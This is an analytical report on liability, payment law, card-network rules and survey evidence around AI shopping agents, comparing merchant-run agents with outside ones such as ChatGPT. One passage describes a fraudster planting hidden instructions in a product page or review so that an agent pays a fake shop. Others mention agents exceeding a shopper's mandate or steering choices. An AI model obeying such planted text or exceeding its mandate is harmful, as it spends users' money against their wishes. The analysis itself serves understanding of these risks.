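| US credit cards: Regulation Z | Someone without actual, implied or apparent authority made it, and she got no benefit | She can dispute goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed |
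| EU: second Payment Services Directive | She did not consent in the way she had agreed with her bank | She can return the jacket to the shop within 14 days, and her card network's rules may allow a chargeback |

Regulation E is the hardest on someone whose agent goes too far. Under its official commentary, a consumer who gives her card to a relative or colleague is fully liable if that person exceeds her permission, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same reasoning to AI, so a payment counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent did something she never intended.

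Other lawyers are less sure. Rosenberg and Mumgaard, of the law firm Baird Holm, treat it as an open question whether a purchase beyond the shopper's limits is authorised. The commentary favours Goodwin's reading, but regulators wrote it about people and have not confirmed that it covers software. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warned that banks could end up paying for agents' mistakes, partly because Regulation E also requires them to correct "incorrect" transfers. But a bank that transferred €120 for a €120 jacket has a good argument that the transfer was correct, even if the jacket was the wrong size.

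A credit card gives the shopper more grounds to dispute a purchase. Under the commentary to Regulation Z, a shop has not delivered "as agreed" if it sends something different from what the buyer ordered. If the agent ordered a large and the shop sent one, the shop has a strong defence. But Goodwin warns that a consumer who dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to call it a delivery failure, and that in practice merchants bear the cost when the issuer accepts the claim.

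In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the bank disputes the claim, it has to prove that the shopper authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used her card may not be enough. The authentication rules for online payments link her approval to an exact amount and payee. A passkey approval of €120 to Kings and Priests is therefore good evidence that she authorised the payment, but it does not include the size of the jacket.

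The card industry may be able to treat purchases that an agent makes while the shopper is asleep as "merchant-initiated transactions". This existing category covers charges that a merchant makes under an earlier permission, such as subscription payments. The shopper proves her identity when she sets up the permission. EU law lets her reclaim such a payment within eight weeks if the permission named no exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. That would help if the jacket cost €220 instead of about €120, but not if it was only the wrong size.

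A merchant's own agent fits the category of merchant-initiated transactions better than an outside agent does. The law firm FBT Gibbons explains that such a transaction must refer back to an earlier authenticated payment, and an outside agent may choose a shop that its user has never dealt with. If the agent instead pays as though the shopper were present, the issuer's security software may detect a data-centre address and no typing, and text a code that the agent cannot receive. Visa's tokens and passkeys are meant to avoid this, but a shop that handles its own customers' repeat orders has less of a problem.

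### What the card networks have changed

Visa released its first rules for agent payments on 18 April, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents that month, although Mastercard had products for them. The fullest public account of Visa's current rules, dated 24 October, is in *Agentic Commerce Chargebacks* (2026) by Chargeflow, a company that fights chargebacks for merchants.

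Under those rules, the company that provides the agent must get the shopper's consent, check her identity and put an expiry date on her instructions. It may use only the criteria she set. A confirmation of each order has to stay available for at least 120 days. The most important clause for liability makes the cardholder responsible for the agent provider's actions, as if she had started the transaction herself.

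That clause is probably less harmful to shoppers than it sounds. Someone who buys a jacket without AI can still dispute the purchase if the shop sends the wrong one, so the clause mainly weakens the argument that "the agent did it, not me". Visa's rules also cannot cancel a shopper's legal rights. But according to the newsletter of the web-agent company TinyFish, Visa holds the cardholder responsible for the agent while also requiring defined instructions and controls. If an agent told to buy only a medium buys a large, the provider has broken its duty, but Visa still holds the shopper responsible.

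Visa's rules for agents do not create a separate dispute procedure. According to TinyFish, neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guides have a code for an agent's mistake or a field for the content of a mandate. A bank has to file a dispute over the jacket under an existing category, such as fraud, goods not as described, or a return that the shop failed to refund. The category determines what the merchant has to prove. PayPal's seller protection works similarly. PayPal judges claims on the transaction itself, whether a person or an AI started it, and asks for evidence such as proof of delivery.

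American Express went further in April, when it announced protection against mistaken purchases by AI agents (Fortune, 2026). Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* gives the example of a user who asks for a quiet hotel room under $250 and gets one beside a busy street. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits the protection to American credit cards and registered agents, and the agent must have sent American Express the shopper's authenticated request. A jacket in the wrong size could qualify. A shop would have to register its own agent to offer customers this protection, whereas OpenAI built ChatGPT Wallet with American Express from the start.

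### The agent exceeds its mandate

If the merchant's own agent orders a large jacket for a customer who asked for a medium, the merchant should refund her, because its own records show that she requested something else. A claim of fraud would probably fail, since the agent was genuine and had permission to buy. A claim that the jacket was not as agreed has a better chance, and her conversation with the agent is likely to be the deciding evidence.

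If ChatGPT makes the same mistake, the shop receives an ordinary order for a large and sends one. The shop has done nothing wrong, so the shopper's complaint is against OpenAI. Goodwin considers the main legal risk to be disputes between users and the companies that provide their agents. These disputes will depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Few people would pursue one over €120. The shopper is more likely to return the jacket or ask her bank for the money back, and the shop has to deal with either.

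The shop can win that chargeback if it can show that she gave the agent permission to buy. But OpenAI holds most of that evidence. Chargeflow notes that Visa requires the agent's provider to keep records but doesn't give the shop automatic access to them, so a shop should find out in advance which records it can get and how quickly.

### The agent misreads a vague request

A shopper who asks an agent for "a jacket with room for a jumper" could mean a large or a loose-cut medium, and the agent may buy the one she did not expect. FBT Gibbons, in an article on who pays when an AI purchase goes wrong, calls such purchases "misauthorized", because the shopper gave real permission and the agent stayed within its settings. JD Supra's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* predicts that shoppers will describe these payments as unauthorised while banks and merchants see valid orders.

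When a shopper buys a jacket through an outside agent, the merchant sees only an order for a large, not the vague request behind it, so she will probably bear the loss if she can't return it. If the merchant runs the agent, it is responsible for what the agent tells her. If the agent said a large would fit over a jumper and the jacket is far too big, she can argue that the shop gave her bad advice.

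The merchant may also have to notice her mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives the example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for someone attending a conference in Paris, Texas, and discusses when such an error is obvious enough that the other party should notice it. American contract law generally lets a person out of a contract if the other side knew, or had reason to know, about a serious mistake. A shop whose agent can see that a customer has bought ten mediums and no larges has more reason to question an order for a large than a shop that receives a single order from ChatGPT. The purchase history that helps a merchant's agent choose could therefore also count against the merchant.

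### The merchant's data is wrong

If a shop advertises a jacket as a medium and sends a large, the merchant pays, whoever ran the agent. The shopper can ask for a chargeback because the shop sent the wrong goods. Her best evidence is the catalogue entry as it stood when she ordered, because an entry the shop corrected a week later proves little.

When an outside agent such as ChatGPT buys the wrong thing, it may have used an old copy of the merchant's catalogue or misread a correct one. To show this, the merchant will need a dated record of what it published. On 26 October, Shopify added a tool that lets merchants review and publish the facts that AI agents receive about their stores. The tool may prevent some errors, but merchants still have to notice mistakes such as a wrong size. If the merchant runs the agent itself, whether the catalogue or the agent was at fault makes little difference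 to the shopper, because the merchant is responsible for both.

### A fraudster uses the agent

If someone takes over the shopper's account and places an order, the payment is unauthorised and she should get most or all of her money back. On an American credit card, she owes at most $50. On an American debit card, the limit rises if she reports the problem late. In the EU, the limit is generally €50, unless she was grossly negligent or dishonest. The issuer or the merchant bears the rest. For online payments, this is usually the merchant, unless the payment passed an extra identity check such as 3-D Secure.

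A merchant's own agent has an advantage when a customer falsely claims fraud. Visa lets merchants defeat some fraud claims by linking the disputed purchase to earlier ones that the customer accepted. Chargeflow explains that the purchases must share an IP address or a device, and that a matching account or delivery address is no substitute. A merchant's app can record the customer's phone, but an order from an outside agent may come from the agent company's server and match neither. Agents that run in the customer's browser, such as Perplexity's Comet, avoid this problem because their requests come from the customer's computer. The advantage also shrinks if the merchant's agent buys while the customer is offline.

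Liability is harder to assign when a fraudster manipulates a genuine agent. For example, the fraudster might hide instructions in a product page that direct the agent to buy from a fake shop. JD Supra warns that such a purchase can follow all the shopper's rules without reflecting what she wanted. The bank may therefore see a valid credential and mandate. A merchant's own agent is less exposed because it buys only from that merchant, but someone could still plant instructions in a customer review. The merchant would struggle to blame the shopper for text on its own site.

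### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

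Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

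The reasoning applies easily to a shop's agent that recommends the wrong size. It is less useful when an agent makes a purchase without saying anything, because Moffatt won by showing he had relied on a misleading statement. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts, even in Canada.

No court appears to have ruled since then on who pays when a shopping agent buys the wrong goods, but two American cases are indirectly relevant. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against a company whose software screened candidates for employers, on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. The ruling was preliminary and concerned employment law, but it suggests that a supplier of AI can sometimes be liable alongside the business that uses it. In August 2026, the appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity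 treated the shopping agent as the shopper's tool. If courts took the same view of purchases, merchants could argue that the shopper is responsible for an outside agent's mistakes. The judges were interpreting a hacking law, so this is only an analogy.

New legislation won't settle who pays any time soon. Chargeflow reports that no American, EU or British law in force settles whether an agent's overspending or wrong purchase is unauthorised. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't cover a jacket in the wrong size. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

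### Whether merchants should want someone else to blame

These rules support an objection to Sinha's advice. A merchant that sells through ChatGPT can blame OpenAI's software for a mistake, but a merchant that runs its own agent has nobody else to blame. Forrester found that more than two in five consumers would blame the AI service if a purchase went wrong. In a survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders by the security company Darwinium, cited by Chargeflow, 39% named the AI provider as liable and 14% named the merchant.

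Blaming OpenAI for a wrong purchase does not make OpenAI pay for it. Chargeflow says merchants absorb the loss by default when a customer disputes an agent's purchase, and the payments company Worldpay considers liability largely unresolved outside simple fraud. Goodwin expects large merchants to shift some of the risk to agent companies by contract, but expects small merchants to lack the bargaining power to do so. A small shop that receives a ChatGPT Wallet order through its normal checkout may have no contract with OpenAI at all.

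A merchant with its own agent may also be able to claim compensation from the agent's supplier. If Nuvei or Arvato Systems provides the agent, the merchant can ask for compensation terms before signing. A merchant that adapts Anthropic's kit probably can't get such terms, since Anthropic offers the code without support or guarantees.

The objection is strongest when an agent exceeds its mandate or a request is vague. In both cases, a merchant that only received the order has a good defence, which it gives up by running the agent itself. When the data is wrong, the merchant loses little by running the agent, because it would have paid anyway.

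The invented shop from earlier expects €25,000 a year in agent sales, or about 208 jackets at €120. If 2% of orders ended in a lost chargeback with a €15 fee, the shop would lose around €560 a year. At 10% it would lose about €2,800, more than a quarter of the €10,000 it had for the agent. Both rates are guesses, because Chargeflow says no public data exists on disputes over agent orders. Goodwin adds that a merchant with many chargebacks risks penalties or losing its payment processor, which would cost far more than the jackets.

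Nuvei's supporters can reply that a merchant with its own agent controls the data, the approval step and the records, so it can prevent more mistakes and has more evidence about those that still happen. FBT Gibbons says five records will decide most disputes: the user's instruction, the agent's permissions when it acted, how it reached its decision, the merchant's terms at the time, and the payment authorisation. A merchant that runs the agent can keep the first four itself and get the payment record from its acquirer, while one that sells through an outside agent normally has only its own terms and the payment record.

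This is a good reply, but FBT Gibbons also expects control over an agent's permissions to help decide who bears a loss, and says this control can work for or against the company that has it. If the log shows that the shopper asked for a medium and the agent ordered a large, the merchant will lose its case. The merchant could still save money by checking the log first and refunding her at once. Good records are probably more useful for deciding which disputes to settle than for winning them.

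### How far approval and evidence help

How much a shopper's approval proves depends on what she saw. If the screen showed "Jacket, €120", her fingerprint is good proof that she agreed to the payment but weak proof that she agreed to a size large. If it showed "Jacket, size L, €120, returns within 30 days", she will struggle to claim that the agent acted without permission. Goodwin advises that a voice prompt or ticked box is not enough, and that the record should show what the shopper reviewed, when, and under what conditions. The participants in the July payment test have not published what their shoppers saw.

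Approval would prevent many purchases that exceed a mandate, and some based on a misreading, because the shopper can notice the size before she pays. It would also stop most people who had stolen her password but not her phone. It would do little to prevent mistakes caused by wrong data, because the screen would show "medium" and she would have no reason to object.

An approval step has another legal benefit for a merchant with its own agent. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, a person can cancel an order that resulted from her own mistake with a company's automated system if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, follow the seller's reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them. A shopper who types "L" by accident may be able to cancel if the shop's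 agent buys at once, but she probably can't rely on this rule if the agent shows her the order first.

Recorded mandates are of limited help when an agent buys the wrong size, because none of the limits Nuvei describes covers size. A mandate with only those limits would show that the shopper allowed up to €130 for clothing from this shop in November, and the large jacket would meet all those conditions. Google's AP2 protocol can also record the approved cart, which is more useful if the cart includes the size. Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments* (2026) warns that setting up an agent is not blanket approval, and that each disputed order needs its own proof of consent.

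Merchants often lack even proof of which agent placed an order. Arkose Labs, a security company whose figures Chargeflow cites, found that only 2.3% of legitimate AI agent sessions between July and September carried a verified signature. ChatGPT's agent signed 78.4% of its sessions, so merchants will have much better evidence for its orders than for those of most other agents.

To help with this problem, Shopify announced on 25 November that it would give merchants more evidence to fight chargebacks on agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Shopify is well placed to collect this evidence because, since September, agents in a shopper's browser have been able to update a Shopify checkout and place the order once the buyer confirms (Southern, 2026, *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*). A record of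 that confirmation, with the size and price the buyer saw, would be strong evidence against a claim that the agent acted alone.

The evidence doesn't guarantee that a merchant wins a dispute, because the customer's bank and card company decide the result. They may give limited weight to a mandate when their dispute forms have no field for it. It is too early to know whether merchants who submit the new evidence win more often. If they do, a small shop on Shopify could get some of the proof that Nuvei's supporters count as an advantage of running an agent, without running one itself.

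## Who keeps the customer, and whether shoppers want a store's agent

In its wider argument about keeping customers, Nuvei assumes that a merchant loses something when an outside agent deals with its shoppers, and that those shoppers would use the merchant's agent instead. There is some evidence on both points, though much of it comes from companies that sell payment services or run shopping agents.

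### What a merchant could lose

Suppose a shopper asks ChatGPT for a white shirt under €60 and buys one from Kings and Priests through it. Compared with a sale to someone browsing its own site, the shop could lose:

- her identity, if the order comes without contact details it may use again
- browsing data, such as which other shirts she looked at
- loyalty, if ChatGPT sends her to a different shop next time
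- add-on sales, such as a belt she would have noticed on the way to the checkout
- control of presentation, because ChatGPT writes the description she reads

The best evidence is about browsing data, which a shop can't collect from people who never visit its site. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) tracked the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. People went on to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit to another site from it, compared with 9.6% for Google.

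This comparison overstates what shops lose, because many people use ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting a letter, which would never have led them to a shop. The data also exclude phones. But Shi and colleagues found signs that ChatGPT does replace some conventional searches. After OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts on 5 February 2025, conventional searches fell by 35.8% among households that already used ChatGPT without an account and had previously searched little. There was no detectable change across all households that already used ChatGPT this way. The light searchers had sent a larger share of their search visits to brands' online shops, and visits to such sites appear to have fallen, although the evidence for this fall is weak.

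No one appears to have measured how often merchants lose a customer's identity when an outside agent handles the sale. Whether they do depends on the agent's terms, but a shop that takes a ChatGPT Wallet order through its own checkout should at least get a delivery address. In the merchant survey for Visa's 2026 shopping index, 31% of 1,185 merchants said they needed to keep control of customer data and transaction insights, and 46% said the same about prices.

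Merchants worry more about loyalty. In the same survey, 41% insisted on preventing agents from redirecting shoppers to competitors. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that 45% of people who use AI for shopping have bought something from a store that was new to them. Some of them would have tried a new shop without AI. When AI did lead a shopper to a new store, another retailer often lost that customer, so a small shop with few regulars may gain more customers than it loses.

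The little evidence available suggests that outside agents don't reduce add-on sales. In a survey by Visa and the polling company Morning Consult, nearly 40% of Americans said an AI tool had led them to buy something they normally wouldn't have considered. Wahba reports that the chief executive of the department store Kohl's said shoppers who came through agents spent more than average. Neither source compares the same shoppers with and without an outside agent, so shops may still be losing some add-on sales.

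Retailers that sell advertising could also lose ad revenue. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*, explains that people who shop through Muse don't see the ads that provide much of Amazon's profit. Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter, less than analysts had forecast, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said outside agents were not the cause.

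A merchant gives up some control over how it is presented, but many merchants don't seem to mind much. PayPal's *What merchants really think about agentic commerce* found that 88% of large American merchants mostly or completely trusted AI platforms to represent their brands accurately, as did 71% of small businesses. They may be too trusting, since PayPal asked for their opinion and did not check what the platforms wrote.

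### Why merchants can't see the whole effect

In October 2026, PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Agent Advantage* reported on a survey of 60 senior e-commerce managers at American merchants with yearly revenue between $50 million and $1 billion. The survey's public page names no sponsor. In the previous 12 months, 90% of the managers had noticed at least one sign of AI shopping. The three most common signs, at 85% each, were: visits "believed to come from" an AI assistant or AI-powered search, customers who had already researched products with an assistant, and customers who mentioned information they got from one. A manager could report the first sign on a hunch, since it required only a belief about where visits came from.

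None of the merchants that sold through their own site or app could "consistently track AI-driven visits through to a completed purchase". Of these merchants, 51% could identify some of the visits, 37% could tell that a visit came from an AI platform but couldn't follow it to a purchase, and 12% couldn't tell agents from people at all. Because the sample was small, about one in twenty such merchants could still have full tracking. The standard was also strict, since a merchant that traced most but not all of its AI visits would presumably have failed it.

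PayPal's figures are much higher. In its survey of 498 American merchants in February and March, nearly half said they actively tracked visits or transactions from AI agents, and almost 95% reported at least partial visibility. Merchants who tracked only visits could answer yes, whereas PYMNTS Intelligence asked about the whole path to a sale. PayPal's merchants were also generally smaller, since its "large" group starts at $20 million in revenue. The group sizes PayPal gives add up to 598 rather than 498, so its percentages may not be exact. The merchant survey for Visa's index falls in between, with 23% able to clearly distinguish AI-driven traffic.

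Merchants can often see that AI is sending them visitors, but not what those visitors are worth. Suppose a shopper reads ChatGPT's recommendation at lunch, then types the shop's address into her phone that evening and buys a €60 shirt. The shop records a direct visit and a sale, and gives ChatGPT no credit. If ChatGPT recommends a competitor's shirt instead, the shop records nothing and can't tell that it lost a sale. When the shop sees a click from ChatGPT followed by a sale, the buyer may be a regular who would have bought the shirt anyway. Because the shop's records can understate or overstate ChatGPT's effect on sales, a merchant can't work out whether outside agents are making it money or losing it money.

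In the October survey, PYMNTS Intelligence found that 82% of managers thought product discovery through AI had helped their business, and none thought it had done harm. Among merchants whose sales had grown in the past year, 91% saw a benefit, compared with 50% of those whose sales had fallen. AI may have helped the growing companies more, but managers who can't trace sales to AI may also be judging it by how business is going in general.

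Better counting of visits wouldn't be enough, because ChatGPT's audience is itself growing. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) compared web pages rewritten to appear more often in AI answers with pages left unchanged. Between January and May 2026, visits from ChatGPT grew 6.1 times for the rewritten pages and 3.5 times for the unchanged ones, so the rewriting accounts for at most a 1.75-fold increase (6.1 ÷ 3.5). Even that may be too high, because the rewritten pages had already been gaining on the others in the months before January.

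A merchant that runs its own agent can record everything from the shopper's first question to the payment, which no merchant in the October survey could do consistently for AI visits. But the records would cover only people who used the agent. To learn how many sales the agent added, the merchant would have to hide it from a random group of shoppers and compare what the two groups bought.

Close to nine in ten merchants with their own site or app told PYMNTS Intelligence that they planned to sell both directly and through agents. Fewer than three in ten would offer agents their full catalogue on the same terms as direct shoppers.

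### What shoppers use and what they trust

Shoppers have adopted AI for research much faster than for payment. In March, PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 5,241 adults in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates for Visa's shopping index, and 48% of online shoppers had used AI to research their latest purchase. Visa Acceptance Solutions, which commissioned the survey, advertises that a third of consumers are "already willing to let AI agents handle payments". But only 23% of American adults trusted generative AI to handle payments for them when Harris polled them in late May for Visa's Trust Index, published in September (Visa, 2026).

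The answers vary widely even within the shopping index:

| What people said | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| They would share payment data with a merchant's AI features, at least case by case | 80% | Shopping index |
| They would let agents buy things, given the right safeguards and benefits | 61% | Shopping index |
| They would let an agent search for and compare products | 56% | Shopping index |
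| They would give an agent access to saved payment credentials | 35% | Shopping index |
| They would give an agent full autonomy | 6% | Shopping index |
| They trust Visa to handle agents' payments | 61% | Trust Index |
| They trust generative AI to handle payments | 23% | Trust Index |

The 48% and the 23% don't conflict, because one measures research and the other measures trust in payment. A shopper can ask ChatGPT about televisions and still want to enter her card number herself.

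The gap between the advertised third and the 23% may come from differences in what people were asked. The "third" appears to be the 35% who would let an agent use their saved payment credentials. Someone might allow that while expecting to approve each purchase, or because their bank would refund a fraudulent one. The Trust Index asked whether people trusted the technology, which is a stricter test. It also asked about "GenAI", which may make people think of a chatbot that makes things up more than a shopping tool.

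The choice of countries probably matters less. Americans were the most reluctant, with 31% saying no conditions would make them comfortable with agents, compared with 12% in Brazil and 9% in the Emirates. The overall figure was 26%, which implies that Americans made up about three-quarters of the sample. Even if half of the Brazilian and Emirati respondents would share their saved credentials, about 30% of the Americans must have agreed for the total to reach 35%. Wording, timing and chance would then account for about seven points of the 12-point difference.

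In Visa's index, 61% of people said they would trust Visa to handle agents' transactions, according to the press release. Forestell (2026), writing for Visa in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*, wrote that trust "jumps to 61%" when Visa secures the transaction. But the question was about a familiar card company, and people might give a similar answer about any of Visa's services. The result doesn't show that displaying Visa's logo would raise trust in an agent from 23% to 61%.

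Neither survey included a question about choosing between a store's agent and an outside one. The closest question was about merchants' AI features, where 41% would share payment data case by case, 26% would allow limited continuous access and 13% would allow full access. These answers support Nuvei's case less than they seem to, because online shoppers already give merchants their card details whenever they buy something.

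Visa's index reports that 22% of online shoppers had used a merchant's assistant, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and other OpenAI tools and 19% for Gemini. But it also reports that only 11% "used a standalone AI platform in last purchase", without explaining how this fits with the 30%. Store assistants trail OpenAI's tools if the 30% is the right comparison, but are twice as widely used as all the standalone services together if the 11% is. Many people may also have used a store's assistant because it was there when they searched, not because they preferred it.

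### What Amazon and Walmart report

The two largest American online retailers say that many customers use their shopping assistants and that those who do place larger orders. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million customers used Amazon's assistant in the past 12 months and that their interactions with it grew 570% in a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the assistant's American users spend 50% more per order than other customers. At Walmart, about half of app users have tried the assistant Sparky, and their orders are about 35% larger, according to Axios' *Walmart extends growth streak under new CEO* (2026).

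These numbers show that shoppers will use a store's assistant, at least at stores this big. They are a weaker measure of how much people rely on it, since someone who asked Alexa a single question in January counts as one of the 400 million. Neither company appears to have published how often users complete a purchase or come back. Repeat purchases would be the most relevant figure for Nuvei's argument about keeping customers, and half of the merchants surveyed for Visa's index said they would judge agents by that figure.

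These orders, like the larger carts Anthropic reported, don't show that the assistants made anyone spend more. People are more likely to ask for help with expensive purchases. If a clothes shop's customers ask about €120 jackets but buy €80 trousers without asking, users of its assistant will spend 50% more per order even if the assistant doesn't change what anyone spends. Frequent customers, who may spend more anyway, are also more likely to come across a new feature.

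Orders through outside agents are also large. Herrera says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said people who shop with Muse spend over $200 per purchase on average. If orders are large with both kinds of agent, part of the reason is probably the kind of shopping people use AI for.

Amazon's results also make it unlikely that the assistant causes the whole 50% difference across a large share of orders. If a fifth of American orders had moved to the assistant over the year and each had grown by half as a result, that alone would have raised sales by 10%. Amazon (2026) reported that its North American sales grew 6% in the third quarter, although an earlier Prime Day, its annual sale, held that figure down. Wahba notes that Kearney's estimate of $12 billion in extra sales from the assistant is about 2% of Amazon's business. A 2% gain is valuable, but a small merchant wouldn't notice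 it amid normal monthly changes in sales.

Sparky, Walmart's shopping assistant, may itself lead customers to place larger orders. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported in May that Sparky's weekly users had more than doubled in a quarter, while their orders were still about 35% larger than other customers'. If the early users had been Walmart's biggest spenders, the newcomers should have narrowed the gap. This evidence is weak, because both figures are rounded and people may still turn to Sparky mainly for big orders.

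### A randomised test of a store's assistant

Much better evidence comes from *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed an experiment at a large international shopping platform. In September and October 2023, the platform gave its own AI chatbot to a random two-thirds of the 44,614 customers who asked a question before buying. The others received the platform's usual automatic message that customer service was unavailable.

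The chatbot raised the share of customers who bought something by 21.7%, from about 6.0% to 7.3%, and sales per customer by 16.3%. It had no significant effect on how much each buyer spent. Because the platform assigned customers at random, the chatbot very likely caused these gains. Amazon's 50% and Walmart's 35% don't support the same causal conclusion.

In the one test that could isolate the effect, a store's assistant increased the number of buyers but not how much each spent. The spending result casts doubt on both retailers' favourite figure. It also weakens the argument about lost add-on sales, because the assistant doesn't seem to have persuaded shoppers to add related items, such as a belt with a shirt. But the chatbot dates from 2023, and a newer agent that fills carts might do better.

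Some of the gain may come from how little help the other customers got. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared human agents working alone with the chatbot backed by human agents who took over when needed. Customers in the second group spent 11.5% more, but this result is less certain statistically. A shop that already answers questions promptly should expect a smaller improvement than one that leaves them unanswered.

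Suppose customers who ask questions account for €50,000 of the invented shop's €500,000 in online sales. A 16.3% gain would add €8,150 in sales, or €3,260 in gross profit at the shop's 40% margin. That is only about a third of the €10,000 a year assumed earlier.

The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that a merchant's own agent mainly serves loyal customers. Across the platform's AI projects, which included better search and product descriptions, the researchers found that newer, less active and lower-spending customers benefited most, perhaps because regulars already know what they want and where to find it. A shop might therefore gain more from an agent that helps new customers, for example with choosing a size, than from one that recognizes regulars.

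All of these customers had already come to the platform and asked it a question. The experiment can't show whether they would have preferred ChatGPT, or whether a store's agent brings back people who have started shopping elsewhere. One of the researchers worked for the platform at the time, and two others consulted for it.

### Whose side the agent is on

Jassy defends Amazon's own assistant as convenient, since it already knows a customer's purchase history, address and payment details. He told analysts that shopping through outside agents was "still not great, nor more convenient" than going directly to a retailer. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Amazon has made it harder for its customers to compare the two by blocking Muse. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by late October, according to Herrera, and over a quarter of its users shopped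 with it. Many people evidently think an outside agent is convenient enough to try.

The store's agent has its clearest advantage after the sale. Amazon's agent can change delivery instructions, explain a charge or refund, and pause a recurring delivery. An outside agent needs the store's cooperation to do any of this. Shoppers also have little reason to suspect the store's agent of bias when they correct an address, though they might be warier when they want to cancel a recurring delivery. In the survey for Visa's index, 46% of consumers said they would let agents start a return, and 41% said they would let them manage subscriptions.

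Shoppers have most reason to doubt a store's agent when it helps them choose products. Of the tasks in the survey, searching and comparing was the one most consumers (56%) would hand to an agent. But a store's agent can compare only what the store sells, and the store earns more if the shopper buys. Merchants also want to stop agents from sending shoppers to competitors, which an honest comparison will sometimes do.

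PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) shows that the doubt extends to agents in general. The September article reported on principles from a group of global banks, who warned about the safety of agentic commerce. Shoppers also have reason to suspect an outside agent that carries advertising. Merchants would need to know whether shoppers distrust a store's agent or an outside one more, and for which purchases, but there seems to be no survey on that.

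Shoppers use store assistants despite their doubts, and Amazon's has 400 million users. But heavy use isn't evidence that the advice is impartial, because most people in the e-book experiment didn't notice when an assistant was steering them. Results for the platform's chatbot are somewhat reassuring. Fang and colleagues found no significant rise in returns among its customers, and their ratings were slightly better, if anything. If the chatbot had been persuading people to buy things they didn't want, returns would probably have risen, although some people keep a bad purchase because returning it is too much trouble.

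Even among shoppers who have moved their product research from Amazon to AI, PYMNTS found that more than half still buy from Amazon. A store's agent could serve such customers well once they arrive, but the store loses their browsing earlier, while they are still asking ChatGPT what to buy. At that stage, a merchant has to rely on its reputation and on the product data it gives to outside agents.
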